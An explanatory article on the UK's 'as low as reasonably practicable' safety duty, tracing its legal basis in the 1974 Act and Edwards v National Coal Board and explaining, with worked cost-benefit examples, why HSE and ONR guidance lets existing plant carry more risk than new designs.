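# Existing installations and new design under the UK's "as low as reasonably practicable" duty

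## The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable

"So far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP, is the standard that British law sets for most safety duties at work. An employer must keep reducing the risks its work creates until the money, time or trouble needed for any further step would far outweigh the safety gained. Engineers and regulators more often call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". It applies to warehouses and nuclear power stations alike, and continues to apply after construction ends. Since a safety measure usually costs more to add to a finished plant than to design into a new one, an old plant can meet the standard and still carry more risk than a new plant of the same kind.

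The standard comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the main statute on safety at work in Great Britain. Under section 2, every employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. This covers, among other things, the provision and maintenance of plant, the handling and storage of substances, training, supervision and the state of the workplace. Section 3 requires employers to run their business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people whom the work may affect, such as a factory's neighbours or a train's passengers, to risks to their health or safety. Neither section exempts old plant. Regulators call whoever carries such a duty, usually an employer or site operator, the dutyholder.

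The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Act across most of industry, including chemical plants and offshore oil and gas, while local authorities enforce it in most shops, offices and restaurants. HSE also used to license nuclear power stations, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does this under the Energy Act 2013. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) enforces the Act on the railways, and a lawyer writing in the trade magazine SHP (2023) points out that only ORR prosecutes under the rail-specific regulations made under the 1974 Act.

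A dutyholder can commit an offence under the Act even if no accident occurs. In 1993, in a case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. HSE relies on this ruling in the principles it publishes for its inspectors, but it limits the dutyholder's task to hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, since any workplace contains far more hazards than anyone could formally assess.

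Under section 40 of the Act, a defendant accused of failing to do something so far as is reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a criminal trial. In February 1975 an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because a defendant in such a case will already have considered, as part of its statutory duty, what means of protecting people were practicable (Hansard, 18 February 1975). Walker assumed that a dutyholder would have weighed the available measures before anything went wrong and could show a court how it did so.

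### Edwards v National Coal Board

Parliament took the phrase "reasonably practicable" from older safety statutes, and the case law on those statutes still guides its meaning, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The side was hard clay with no timber or lining to hold it, and it gave way along an undetected slippery surface inside the clay. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran the mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably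 practicable.

The Board argued that the side of the road had looked firm, and that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, at a wholly unreasonable cost. The court rejected this all-or-nothing choice and held that the Board had to consider the roads that needed support. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The Board therefore failed to discharge its burden. The measure in dispute was what engineers now call a retrofit, a safety measure added to something already built and in use.

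Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The Board, as owner, should have weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner meets its burden of proof if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". It must make this comparison before the accident, so a calculation commissioned for its defence comes too late. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should carry.

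The word "gross" makes the test stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains to new inspectors that a dutyholder must adopt a measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove. A measure that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth is therefore still compulsory. In HSE's two deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real decisions lie somewhere in between, and HSE has no formula for them, though it uses the term "proportion factor" for the ratio of cost to benefit above which the disproportion counts as gross.

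A dutyholder cannot justify doing less by saying it lacks the money, because HSE and ONR hold large and small dutyholders to the same standard. Where several options are reasonably practicable, the dutyholder must choose the one, or the combination, that leaves the least residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the measures are in place. HSE will not accept an option that protects people less, even if it is much cheaper.

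HSE tells its staff that a hazard will sometimes harm people even when the dutyholder has reduced the risk as far as the law requires.

### Two names for one test

The 1974 Act and most regulations under it use SFAIRP. Risk specialists prefer ALARP, which describes the level that a risk should reach, while SFAIRP describes how far the dutyholder must go. Both terms contain the words "reasonably practicable", so both require the same weighing of risk against money, time and trouble. HSE therefore applies the same tests to both, but in legal documents a prosecutor must use the exact term in the legislation.

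HSE also applies the test to some duties that are worded differently. The regulations on major accident hazards, which apply to sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, require operators to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. HSE regards this as equivalent to reducing the risk of a major accident ALARP. But where the law sets a definite requirement, such as a numerical limit on a radiation dose, the dutyholder must meet it whether or not doing so is reasonably practicable.

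### Relevant good practice

Few dutyholders carry out Asquith's computation in figures. Most hazards have few sensible options for control, and people have weighed them many times before. HSE therefore compares what a dutyholder does with relevant good practice, the risk controls that it recognises as normally satisfying the law in a given situation. It agrees these controls in discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations and others, and it thinks this comparison accounts for probably the majority of its judgements. Although the legal duty is unchanged, an employer that adopts the recognised controls does not need to work out the risk, the cost and the acceptability of the remaining risk, because those who established the practice have already considered them.

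Good practice for a machine with moving parts that could injure someone is to fit a guard. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's fullest public account of how it reaches its decisions, uses this example to show that such controls are required however short the exposure. An inspector would not accept the argument that a machine is used too briefly to justify the cost of a guard.

Among the sources of good practice, Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special status under the 1974 Act, carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, the standards of bodies such as the British Standards Institution, and the unwritten but well-established practices of an industry. Following industry practice is a weak defence on its own, since HSE warns that even a universal practice may fall short of ALARP. Some companies go beyond good practice to protect their reputation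 or because they have agreed it with their staff. HSE tells inspectors not to enforce these higher standards until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors reissued in October 2025, describes good practice as a concept of regulatory policy with no basis in legislation. A court would probably find the regulator's view persuasive, but a dutyholder may choose another route if it reduces the risk to ALARP. The regulators expect anyone who departs from good practice to show that the alternative protects people at least as well. Good practice also changes, because new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable and new knowledge may show that a hazard is worse than previously thought. An unchanged plant can therefore fall behind good practice.

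Where a technology is new, or a site is complex and highly hazardous, there may be no good practice that covers all the risks. The dutyholder then follows the good practice that exists and works from first principles for the rest. For ONR, this comes down to asking what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do it. Experienced engineers can often answer by judgement alone when a measure is plainly cheap and effective or plainly expensive and marginal. In harder cases, the dutyholder may put a monetary value on the risk reduction and compare it with the cost. ONR accepts such an analysis as support for an argument but not as the whole argument, partly because so many of its inputs are uncertain.

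### The tolerability of risk

Asquith's scale compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, but it does not show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Regulators judge that using the tolerability of risk framework, which HSE first published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended to all work activities in *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, widest at the top, with risk increasing from bottom to top. In the unacceptable region at the top, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going. In the broadly acceptable region at the bottom, risks are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region is between them. "Tolerable" is narrower than "acceptable" here and means that society is willing to live with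 a risk for certain benefits, on the understanding that those responsible have assessed it properly, keep it ALARP and review it from time to time.

HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries for the risk of death. The line between tolerable and unacceptable risk is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The line between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk is 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE compares that last figure with the ordinary background risk of death, which it puts at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

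These are guidelines, and HSE writes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying (including offshore oil and gas) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, all far below the limit for workers. But these are industry averages, and regulators apply the limits to a hypothetical person in a defined position, often the one most exposed to the hazard. A particular job can therefore come much closer to the limit than its industry's average suggests. The figures also leave out accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It derived this criterion from the risks around the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames,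 which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

The legal duty is separate from the framework, but the triangle makes them easy to confuse because HSE names ALARP as a condition of the middle region. ONR states that dutyholders must reduce risks to ALARP whatever the size of the risk. For example, if a worker's risk of death from a machine is one in two million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, but an employer who could halve it with a cheap guard and leaves the guard off is probably breaking the law. An operator may also have done everything reasonably practicable and still have a risk in the unacceptable region.

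The regions mainly determine how the regulator responds. For nuclear sites, ONR expresses them as nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. ONR expects urgent action when a risk is above the level. It does not usually press for further improvement once the risk is down to the objective, although the operator's legal duty is unchanged.

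### The safety case

An employer with five or more staff must record the significant findings of its risk assessment. Where an accident could be catastrophic, the operator must also produce a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is safe enough to operate. Condition 23 of every nuclear site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to identify the limits within which the operation must stay. Offshore oil and gas installations have their own safety case regulations.

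No law explicitly requires a document proving that a risk is ALARP, but ONR expects the operator to prove it in the safety case and to show which further measures it considered and why it rejected them. ONR's inspectors check samples of the case, looking at more of it where the hazard is greater. If a design submitted to HSE does not reduce risks ALARP, HSE may reject the safety case, ask for a different option or stop further work.

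ONR treats the duty as continuing after acceptance, throughout the life of the plant. It expects operators to review their assessments periodically and reduce risk further wherever this has become reasonably practicable.

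## What the guidance says about new and existing plant

HSE explains why an old plant may lawfully carry more risk than a new one in "New versus existing plant", a short passage in its published principles for inspectors. HSE writes that a measure ALARP requires in a new plant may not be reasonably practicable to add to an existing one, even if it has become good practice for every new plant.

In this passage, HSE names four factors that could lead to the difference: how practicable it is to retrofit the measure, the extra cost of retrofitting it compared with designing it in, the risks of the installation work, and the projected lifetime of the plant. HSE gives no figures, age limits or examples here.

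### The four factors

A designer can make room for a blast wall by changing the drawings, but a finished plant may lack the space or have foundations too weak to carry it. Practicability covers obstacles like these, but an obstacle in one place does not excuse the dutyholder from considering the measure elsewhere on the site. If a measure would cost too much across an entire system, HSE still wants the dutyholder to consider it location by location, because it may be reasonably practicable where the risk is particularly high or the cost is low. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Edwards*.

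The extra cost, or retrofit premium, arises partly because the operator may have to stop a running plant to do the work. HSE counts a temporary shutdown as part of the sacrifice, along with the cost of installing, operating and maintaining the measure. But it expects the operator to keep shutdown costs to a minimum, for instance by fitting measures during planned maintenance. Stopping production solely to fit a new valve may not be reasonably practicable, but the operator may still have to fit it during next year's maintenance shutdown.

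Adding a safety measure to a plant that has run for years can endanger the workers who install it, because they may have to cut, weld or climb close to hazardous materials. The builders of a new plant can do such work before the materials arrive. HSE tells inspectors to weigh the installation risk against the measure's benefits once it is in place. Elsewhere in the principles, it discusses scaffold fans, the screens that protect passers-by from falling objects but expose the scaffolders who put them up to a risk of falling. The contractor must properly control both risks, and should not put up the fans if the risk to the scaffolders is still greater than the risk to passers-by. By the same reasoning, an operator should not install a retrofit that would endanger its fitters more than it would protect everyone else.

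The projected lifetime matters because a measure is useful only while the plant runs. The plant's age is not one of the four factors. The owner of a ten-year-old plant that will close in two years may have a strong argument against adding a measure, while an owner who plans to run a 40-year-old plant for another 30 years can make little use of this factor. ONR accepts arguments based on a short remaining life only under certain conditions, mainly that the closing date is irrevocably fixed.

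All four factors tend to weaken the case for upgrading an old plant. But an old plant also poses a higher risk, and the greater the risk, the more harm a retrofit can prevent and the more the operator must be prepared to spend.

### Comparing an old plant with current good practice

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a companion to the principles, contains a procedure for applying this guidance to a particular plant. Operators follow it when they carry out a safety review, plan an upgrade or consider a retrofit.

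The operator first compares its existing measures with today's good practice, whatever the standards were when the plant opened. It should also ask whether that good practice is still adequate.

The operator then adopts the good-practice measures so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that some measures it expects of new plant may not be reasonably practicable on existing plant. The operator must then look for other ways to reduce the risk, such as a partial solution or an alternative measure. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells new inspectors that the law may require a partial upgrade even where it does not require a full one, so an operator must do more than show that the full upgrade is too expensive.

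If a standards body later tightens a code or standard, the operator should reassess whether the plant can meet the new version and upgrade it if that is reasonably practicable. HSE makes no exception for plant that complied with the previous version, although some technical standards do.

Where one accident could harm many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. An operator is therefore unlikely to persuade an inspector just by arguing that its old plant will probably never need the missing measure.

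HSE expects more of a new plant because the design stage offers the most scope for reducing risk. The designer must start from current good practice and then consider whether any further measures are reasonably practicable. Under HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, a new facility should carry no more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions. HSE suggests that the designer start with the safest practicable option and move to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. HSE also applies this guidance to significant modifications of major hazard sites, so an operator that substantially alters an old plant should expect HSE to assess the alteration as a new design.

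### Two starting points

For an existing plant, HSE compares the risk and sacrifice of each option with those of the present situation. A plant still under construction has no such baseline, and its builder cannot separate the cost of reducing risk from the cost of building. HSE therefore starts from an option that it already knows to be reasonably practicable, such as one that represents existing good practice, and compares other options with that.

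A hypothetical example shows how the starting point can change the answer. Solvent vapour can leak inside a process building, and closing a valve quickly enough prevents an explosion. The table lists four possible arrangements, with the price of each and the monetary value of the harm engineers would still expect over the building's life.

| Arrangement | Price | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
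| No detector | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Detector sounds an alarm and an operator closes the valve | £300,000 | £150,000 |
| Detector closes the valve automatically (current good practice) | £500,000 | £50,000 |
| Two independent automatic systems | £700,000 | £10,000 |

Suppose these figures apply to both an old building and a new one, and an inspector would treat a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. The old building already has the alarm. Replacing it with the automatic system would cost £500,000 and remove £100,000 of expected harm. The cost is five times the benefit, so the operator may keep the alarm. The designer of the new building starts from the automatic system. Choosing the alarm instead would save £200,000 but leave £100,000 more expected harm. The automatic system's extra cost is twice its extra benefit, so the designer must keep it.

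The new building is safer although the hazard, the prices and the remaining life are identical. The owner of the old building has already paid for the alarm, which removes most of the harm, and must now weigh the full price of the automatic system against the small amount of harm that remains. The owner must still look for a partial measure. If fitting a motor to the existing valve and connecting it to the existing detector would cost £150,000 and remove £80,000 of harm, the owner would have to do it because the cost would be less than twice the benefit.

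When the assessment starts from the present situation, the owner of an old plant may also have to do more than the designer of a new one. Suppose the old building has no detector. Two independent automatic systems would cost £700,000 and remove £990,000 of harm, so they pass the test. HSE requires the dutyholder to choose the option with the least residual risk among those that pass, so the owner would have to install both systems. In the new building, the second system would add £200,000 to the price of the first and remove only another £40,000 of harm, so the designer could leave it out.

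Taken literally, HSE's rule that every option should have the same baseline would make the worst old building safer than a new one. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's circular for inspectors in its Hazardous Installations Directorate, contains the same rule. The design guidance suggests a more sensible approach, because it draws attention to step changes in risk or sacrifice between one option and the next. An inspector who looked at each step separately would see that the second system adds little in either building.

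### Whether HSE accepts less than good practice

HSE writes in *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* that it "does not normally accept a lower standard of protection" than current good practice would provide. Five paragraphs later, it accepts that an old plant may not meet all the good practice expected of a new one. If current good practice is the minimum, it is not obvious how an old plant can lawfully fall below it.

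The preceding paragraph of the same document partly answers the question. HSE expects a new plant to apply current good practice, and an existing plant to apply it "to the extent necessary to satisfy the relevant law". For most safety duties the relevant law is the SFAIRP test. An existing plant may therefore fall short of good practice only where meeting it would involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice, and section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the operator to prove this. On this reading, "normally" allows an exception for operators who can do so.

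Under the procedure, the operator of an old plant first compares it with current good practice and adopts as much of that practice as is reasonably practicable. HSE recognises a standard as good practice only for "a particular relevant case", so if a standard was written for new plants, an operator might argue that it is not relevant to an old one and that there is no gap to justify. But the procedure would have little purpose if the operator could dismiss the comparison because the plant was old.

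The concession to existing plant therefore covers only a shortfall that would be grossly disproportionate to remove. To rely on the concession, the operator needs evidence about the particular plant and measure.

### A continuing duty

A lawful decision not to retrofit may later stop being justified. The equipment may become cheaper, a planned shutdown may reduce the cost of installation, research may show that the hazard is worse than previously thought, or the owner may decide to keep the plant open for longer. Any of these changes can make the retrofit reasonably practicable, and the operator then has to carry it out.

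In its circular on the approach of the Hazardous Installations Directorate, HSE described a continuing duty to keep the risks and the possible measures under review. Inspectors were to expect operators to adopt new technology unless the operators could demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". This is a demanding standard for a plant with ageing technology, though the operator still has a defence.

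The dutyholder for an old plant should look at new controls from time to time, but has to adopt only those that the usual ALARP test requires. HSE tells new inspectors that it is a fallacy to think ALARP requires standards to rise continually. HSE should also accept a relaxation of controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly less dangerous than people believed, provided the risks remain ALARP.

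The legal duty remains even where HSE chooses not to pursue a small improvement to a broadly acceptable risk. Nothing in HSE's guidance exempts plant from that duty because of its age.

### ONR's wording

ONR's October 2025 guide contains much the same rule for nuclear sites. ONR expects an operator that reviews or upgrades an older facility to compare its safety arrangements with modern good practice, "even if those standards weren't in place when the facility was built". Where modifying the facility to meet modern standards is not reasonably practicable, ONR expects the operator to look for partial measures, new technology or other practices as they become available. But it does not "usually" accept less protection than current good practice achieves, so its guide contains the same tension as HSE's.

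ONR tells operators to consider the facility's age, its future use and any remaining issues when they decide what is practicable. HSE refers to the plant's projected lifetime but does not name age. ONR also warns that ageing facilities may have eroded safety margins, so it does not treat age simply as an excuse for doing less. An old reactor may have fewer years left to benefit from a retrofit, but it may also need the retrofit more.

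ONR also notes that an operator can sometimes reduce the risk sooner by installing a simple measure quickly and a fuller one later. It warns that a new safety measure can bring new risks, for example by activating when it should not. These risks last as long as the measure is in place, so they belong in the comparison alongside the risk of installing it.

A company that builds several reactors to one design may use the last one as a template for the next, generally without reopening the earlier reactor's ALARP arguments. ONR allows this where the overall nuclear risks are low, the timescales are reasonable and the company makes a suitable case. The company must still take account of what it learned from building and operating the earlier reactor, and make any changes needed to reduce the risks ALARP.

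ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft not in force, covers installations that were designed to earlier standards or have deteriorated. It says that if such an installation exceeds a Basic Safety Level, inspectors should give significant attention to whether further improvements are reasonably practicable. HSE asked the same question in 2001, and the draft reserves the closest scrutiny for old plants with the highest risks.

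### The standing of these texts

HSE no longer presents its passage on new and existing plant as current guidance. *Expert guidance on risk management*, an older version of HSE's landing page, lists the principles, the good-practice document, the design guidance and three other ALARP documents as guidance to HSE staff. On the page updated on 30 June 2025, HSE (2025) announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, published in 2001 and slightly updated in 2003. It calls these guidelines "historical" and directs readers to copies in the National Archives.

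HSE gave no date for new guidelines in that announcement, and it does not appear to have published any since. It is also turning the tolerability of risk framework into web pages and has promised not to change the framework's principles. That promise does not cover the ALARP guidelines, so HSE can still reword the concession to existing plant. HSE has also withdrawn the circular for its Hazardous Installations Directorate, and the page with the withdrawal notice, last updated on 30 January 2026, lists no replacement.

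The review has not changed the law, which rests on the 1974 Act and *Edwards*. HSE always presented its guidelines as its own reading of what the courts require and left the final decision to the courts. An operator that relied on the 2001 passage can still make the same argument about its plant but can no longer cite the passage as HSE's current policy. ONR's guide remains in force and is due for review in January 2029. It still refers inspectors to HSE's ALARP guidance for cost-benefit analysis, although HSE had called that guidance historical four months before ONR issued the guide.

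The newest official document on ALARP, the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), covers only the nuclear industry. It does not replace the existing guidance or introduce new requirements. It is still relevant to older plant because it encourages regulators and operators to respect earlier decisions as long as the circumstances still apply. However, it also describes demonstrating ALARP as a continuous process.

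A change to the test itself could matter more than the wording of any guidance. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, commissioned by the Prime Minister and led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended new regulations under the 1974 Act. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* explains that the test would become what is proportionate given the level of risk, rather than whether a measure is grossly disproportionate. The taskforce was responding to a judge's remark in *Quantum v Baker* that the gross disproportion test is "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

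Such a change would probably widen the gap between old and new plant, because owners could more easily refuse a retrofit that costs more than its benefit is worth. In the invented case above, the owner of the old building might no longer have to fit even the £150,000 motor, since it costs nearly twice the value of the harm it would prevent.

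## Weighing the cost of a retrofit against the risk it removes

An operator that refuses a retrofit because of its price has to compare that price with the risk the retrofit would remove. HSE publishes rules for doing this by cost-benefit analysis, which values both in pounds. The retrofit premium raises the cost, while a short remaining plant life and any danger in fitting the retrofit reduce the benefit. For many decisions HSE expects only a simple comparison, but it expects a more rigorous one where the hazard is major.

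### What counts as cost

Inspectors check an operator's figures against HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. The operator may count the costs of installation, operation, maintenance, staff training, any shutdown made solely to fit the measure, and any lasting loss of output, for example because a new guard slows a machine.

When a retrofit only delays output, HSE allows the operator to count just the interest it loses through the delay and some operating costs. A month's shutdown of an oil platform is an example, because the oil stays in the field and can be sold later. If £1 million of sales moves back by a year, the allowable cost is roughly a year's interest on £1 million.

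The operator cannot count a shutdown that it had already planned as a cost of the measure. If it rejects a measure largely because of lost output, it should show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the decision. HSE also excludes costs that fall on other people, the extra price of a more elaborate measure than the job needs, and any spending that serves a purpose other than safety. It does not consider the owner's finances or whether a particular project would remain viable.

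The operator must then subtract any savings from the measure, such as lower running costs or avoided damage to the plant, to get the net cost. Whether the operator subtracts a saving from the cost or counts it as a safety benefit matters, because the proportion factor multiplies only benefits. If a measure would prevent £10,000 of damage, subtracting that from the cost adds £10,000 to the case for fitting it, whereas counting it as a safety benefit adds £100,000 at a proportion factor of 10. HSE accepts that an operator may need to count avoided damage as a benefit where the damaged plant itself protects people, such as a plant that treats hazardous waste, and acknowledges that this favours safety.

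### Why retrofits cost more

Besides stopping production, a retrofit may require the operator to move pipes or strengthen a structure not designed to carry the new equipment. HSE gives no typical figure for the extra cost, although its laboratory and outside consultants compiled a database of the costs of safety measures for its assessors.

A plant's layout can make a change expensive even before the plant is built. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) gives the example of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven foreign design assessed in the UK. Its used fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm limit on lifts at the Sizewell B power station as good practice. One alternative, a ramp, needed a structure 230 metres long and would effectively have meant redesigning the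 whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the challenge had taken a good deal of time and money.

### The formula

HSE divides the cost of a measure by its benefit, and the operator need not fit the measure if the result is greater than the proportion factor. For a measure that prevents deaths, this means that the operator may refuse it only if

**C > F × D × V × T**

where C is the net cost, F the proportion factor, D the number of deaths the measure averts in an average year, V the value of preventing a fatality and T the remaining life in years. The right-hand side is a spending ceiling. Halving any term on that side, including the remaining life, halves the ceiling.

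This version counts only deaths. HSE also includes injuries, ill health, and the costs of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination. In HSE's example, a chemical plant with 25 years left has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values removing this risk completely at £9,283, of which the deaths account for £6,684. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. The sum is small for an accident on that scale because the explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening in the 25 years.

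### The value of preventing a fatality

The value of preventing a fatality is the sum an analyst assigns to reducing many people's small risks by enough to prevent one death on average. It is not a price on any known person's life. HSE's figure covers the human cost of a death, lost output and medical costs. In 2003 it was £1,336,800, or twice that for a death from cancer. By 2008 it was about £1.65 million, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major hazard sites.

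Both figures are out of date because prices have risen and HSE assumes that the value also grows in real terms with national income per head. An operator that uses an old figure understates the benefit of every measure it assesses. The worked example below uses a round £2 million.

### Proportion factors

HSE's divisions have relied on rules of thumb for the proportion factor. In its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors later used these figures as their starting point.

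*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's withdrawn circular for hazardous installations, tied the factor to the tolerability of risk. It set the factor at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, for a risk close to broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more for a risk at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Between the two, inspectors had to use their judgement. HSE's withdrawn guide for major hazard sites instead gives 10 as a suggested upper value, and HSE says there that it is unclear how the factor rises with the risk. In the unacceptable region, operators must fit measures almost regardless of cost.

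In the broadly acceptable region, the same guide assumes a factor of zero for operators that follow good practice. The legal duty still applies to these operators, and they should consider obvious and cheap measures.

HSE warns in the circular that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It therefore expects operators to test how much their answer changes with the inputs. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three and the cost exceeds the ceiling by a smaller factor, HSE does not consider the result a compelling reason to reject the measure, unless the operator has already used the most cautious input.

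### A worked example

Suppose an explosion at a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill ten members of the public. On average, it kills 0.001 people a year. A safety system that removes 90% of the risk averts 0.0009 deaths a year, which is worth £1,800 at £2 million per death. Someone who is always close to the plant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed each year. This is HSE's limit for members of the public, so a disproportion factor of 10 is appropriate, and the operator must be prepared to spend up to £18,000 for each year of the plant's remaining life.

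The safety system costs £300,000 if the designer includes it from the start and £900,000 as a retrofit. An alarm that would only halve the risk costs £60,000. These prices are invented, and the table leaves out discounting.

| Plant and measure | Remaining life | Benefit | Ceiling (factor 10) | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plant, safety system designed in | 40 years | £72,000 | £720,000 | £300,000 | 4.2 |
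| Existing plant, safety system as a retrofit | 40 years | £72,000 | £720,000 | £900,000 | 12.5 |
| Existing plant, safety system as a retrofit | 8 years | £14,400 | £144,000 | £900,000 | 62.5 |
| Existing plant, alarm | 8 years | £8,000 | £80,000 | £60,000 | 7.5 |

The new plant must have the safety system, but the plant with eight years left needs only the alarm. Both operators then comply with the law, although an explosion is five times as likely at the old plant (1 in 20,000 a year) as at the new one (1 in 100,000).

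The plant with eight years left can justify spending only £144,000, less than half the designed-in price of £300,000, so the retrofit premium makes no difference to it. At £18,000 a year, a plant needs about 17 years of remaining life to justify the designed-in price and 50 years to justify the retrofit price of £900,000. The premium therefore changes the decision only for plants with between 17 and 50 years left.

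An existing plant with 40 years left is in this range, and its operator has a weak case for refusing the system because the cost exceeds the ceiling by only a quarter, well within the uncertainty of most accident estimates. The operator must also consider the timing of the work. If £350,000 of the £900,000 is output lost in a special shutdown, fitting the system during planned maintenance would cost £550,000, which is below the ceiling, and the operator would have to fit it then. For the plant with eight years left, £550,000 is still almost four times the ceiling.

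The value used for preventing a fatality can also change the answer. If an operator used HSE's 2003 figure, the cost ceiling for the alarm would fall to about £53,000, and the operator would wrongly conclude that it could leave the alarm out.

### Discounting and installation risk

Most of the cost of a retrofit comes at the start, while the benefits arrive over many years. Analysts discount future sums because people generally prefer to receive benefits sooner and pay costs later. The Treasury recommends a rate of 3.5% a year. HSE assumes that the value people place on safety rises by about 2% a year as they become richer, so it discounts safety benefits at 1.5%. HSE's *Annex 1*, the cost analysis for its 2026 consultation on the rules for reporting workplace accidents, uses the same two rates.

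Discounting at 1.5% lowers the safety system's ceiling by a quarter over 40 years, from £720,000 to about £538,000, and by 6% over eight years, to about £135,000. The ceiling for the longer-lived plant is now four times the other plant's, down from five times. The alarm's ceiling falls to about £75,000. None of the decisions in the table changes. But before discounting, the plant with 40 years left had to fit the system during planned maintenance for £550,000, and that cost is now about 2% above the ceiling. An excess that small would not be a compelling reason to refuse the work. HSE applies still lower rates to sums more than 30 years ahead, so the true 40-year ceiling would be slightly higher.

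Discounting can also favour a measure if much of its cost is in the future. Maintenance of £5,000 a year for 40 years adds up to £200,000, but at 3.5% its present value is only about £107,000. An operator that rejects such a measure without discounting therefore has to show that discounting would not change the decision.

The risk of installing a retrofit is subtracted from its benefit. Suppose that fitting the safety system while the plant is running takes a month of welding, during which an explosion is ten times as likely as usual. The work then adds 0.00075 expected deaths, as many as the finished system would avert in ten months. At the same value and factor, this lowers the ceiling by £15,000 whatever the remaining life, which is about 2% of the 40-year ceiling and 10% of the eight-year ceiling. If the plant closed within ten months of the work being finished, the retrofit would do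 more harm than good.

HSE treats the risk this way only when it comes from the hazard the measure controls. The operator must assess any other hazard, such as a fitter's fall from a ladder, separately, as with the scaffold fans.

### Whether the concession rewards cheap building

The formula appears to reward builders for leaving out safety measures. Suppose the builder of the new plant leaves out the £300,000 safety system. When the plant opens, with 40 years ahead of it, adding the system costs £900,000, which is above the £720,000 ceiling. The builder can now argue that the system is not reasonably practicable, and it has spent £300,000 less than a competitor that obeyed the law. HSE's list of deductions from cost does not include money the owner saved by leaving the measure out. The formula also appears to reward delay. Each year that the owner of the old plant puts off the alarm, the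 ceiling falls by £10,000, so after three years it is £50,000 and the owner can refuse to fit the alarm.

But both of these owners have already broken the law, because the safety system was reasonably practicable when the builder designed the plant, and so was the alarm three years ago. Leaving them out was an offence whether or not anyone came to harm, and HSE can stop the work on a new major hazard site before it opens. However, the law deters only a builder who expects an inspector to notice the omission, and inspectors do not check every part of a design.

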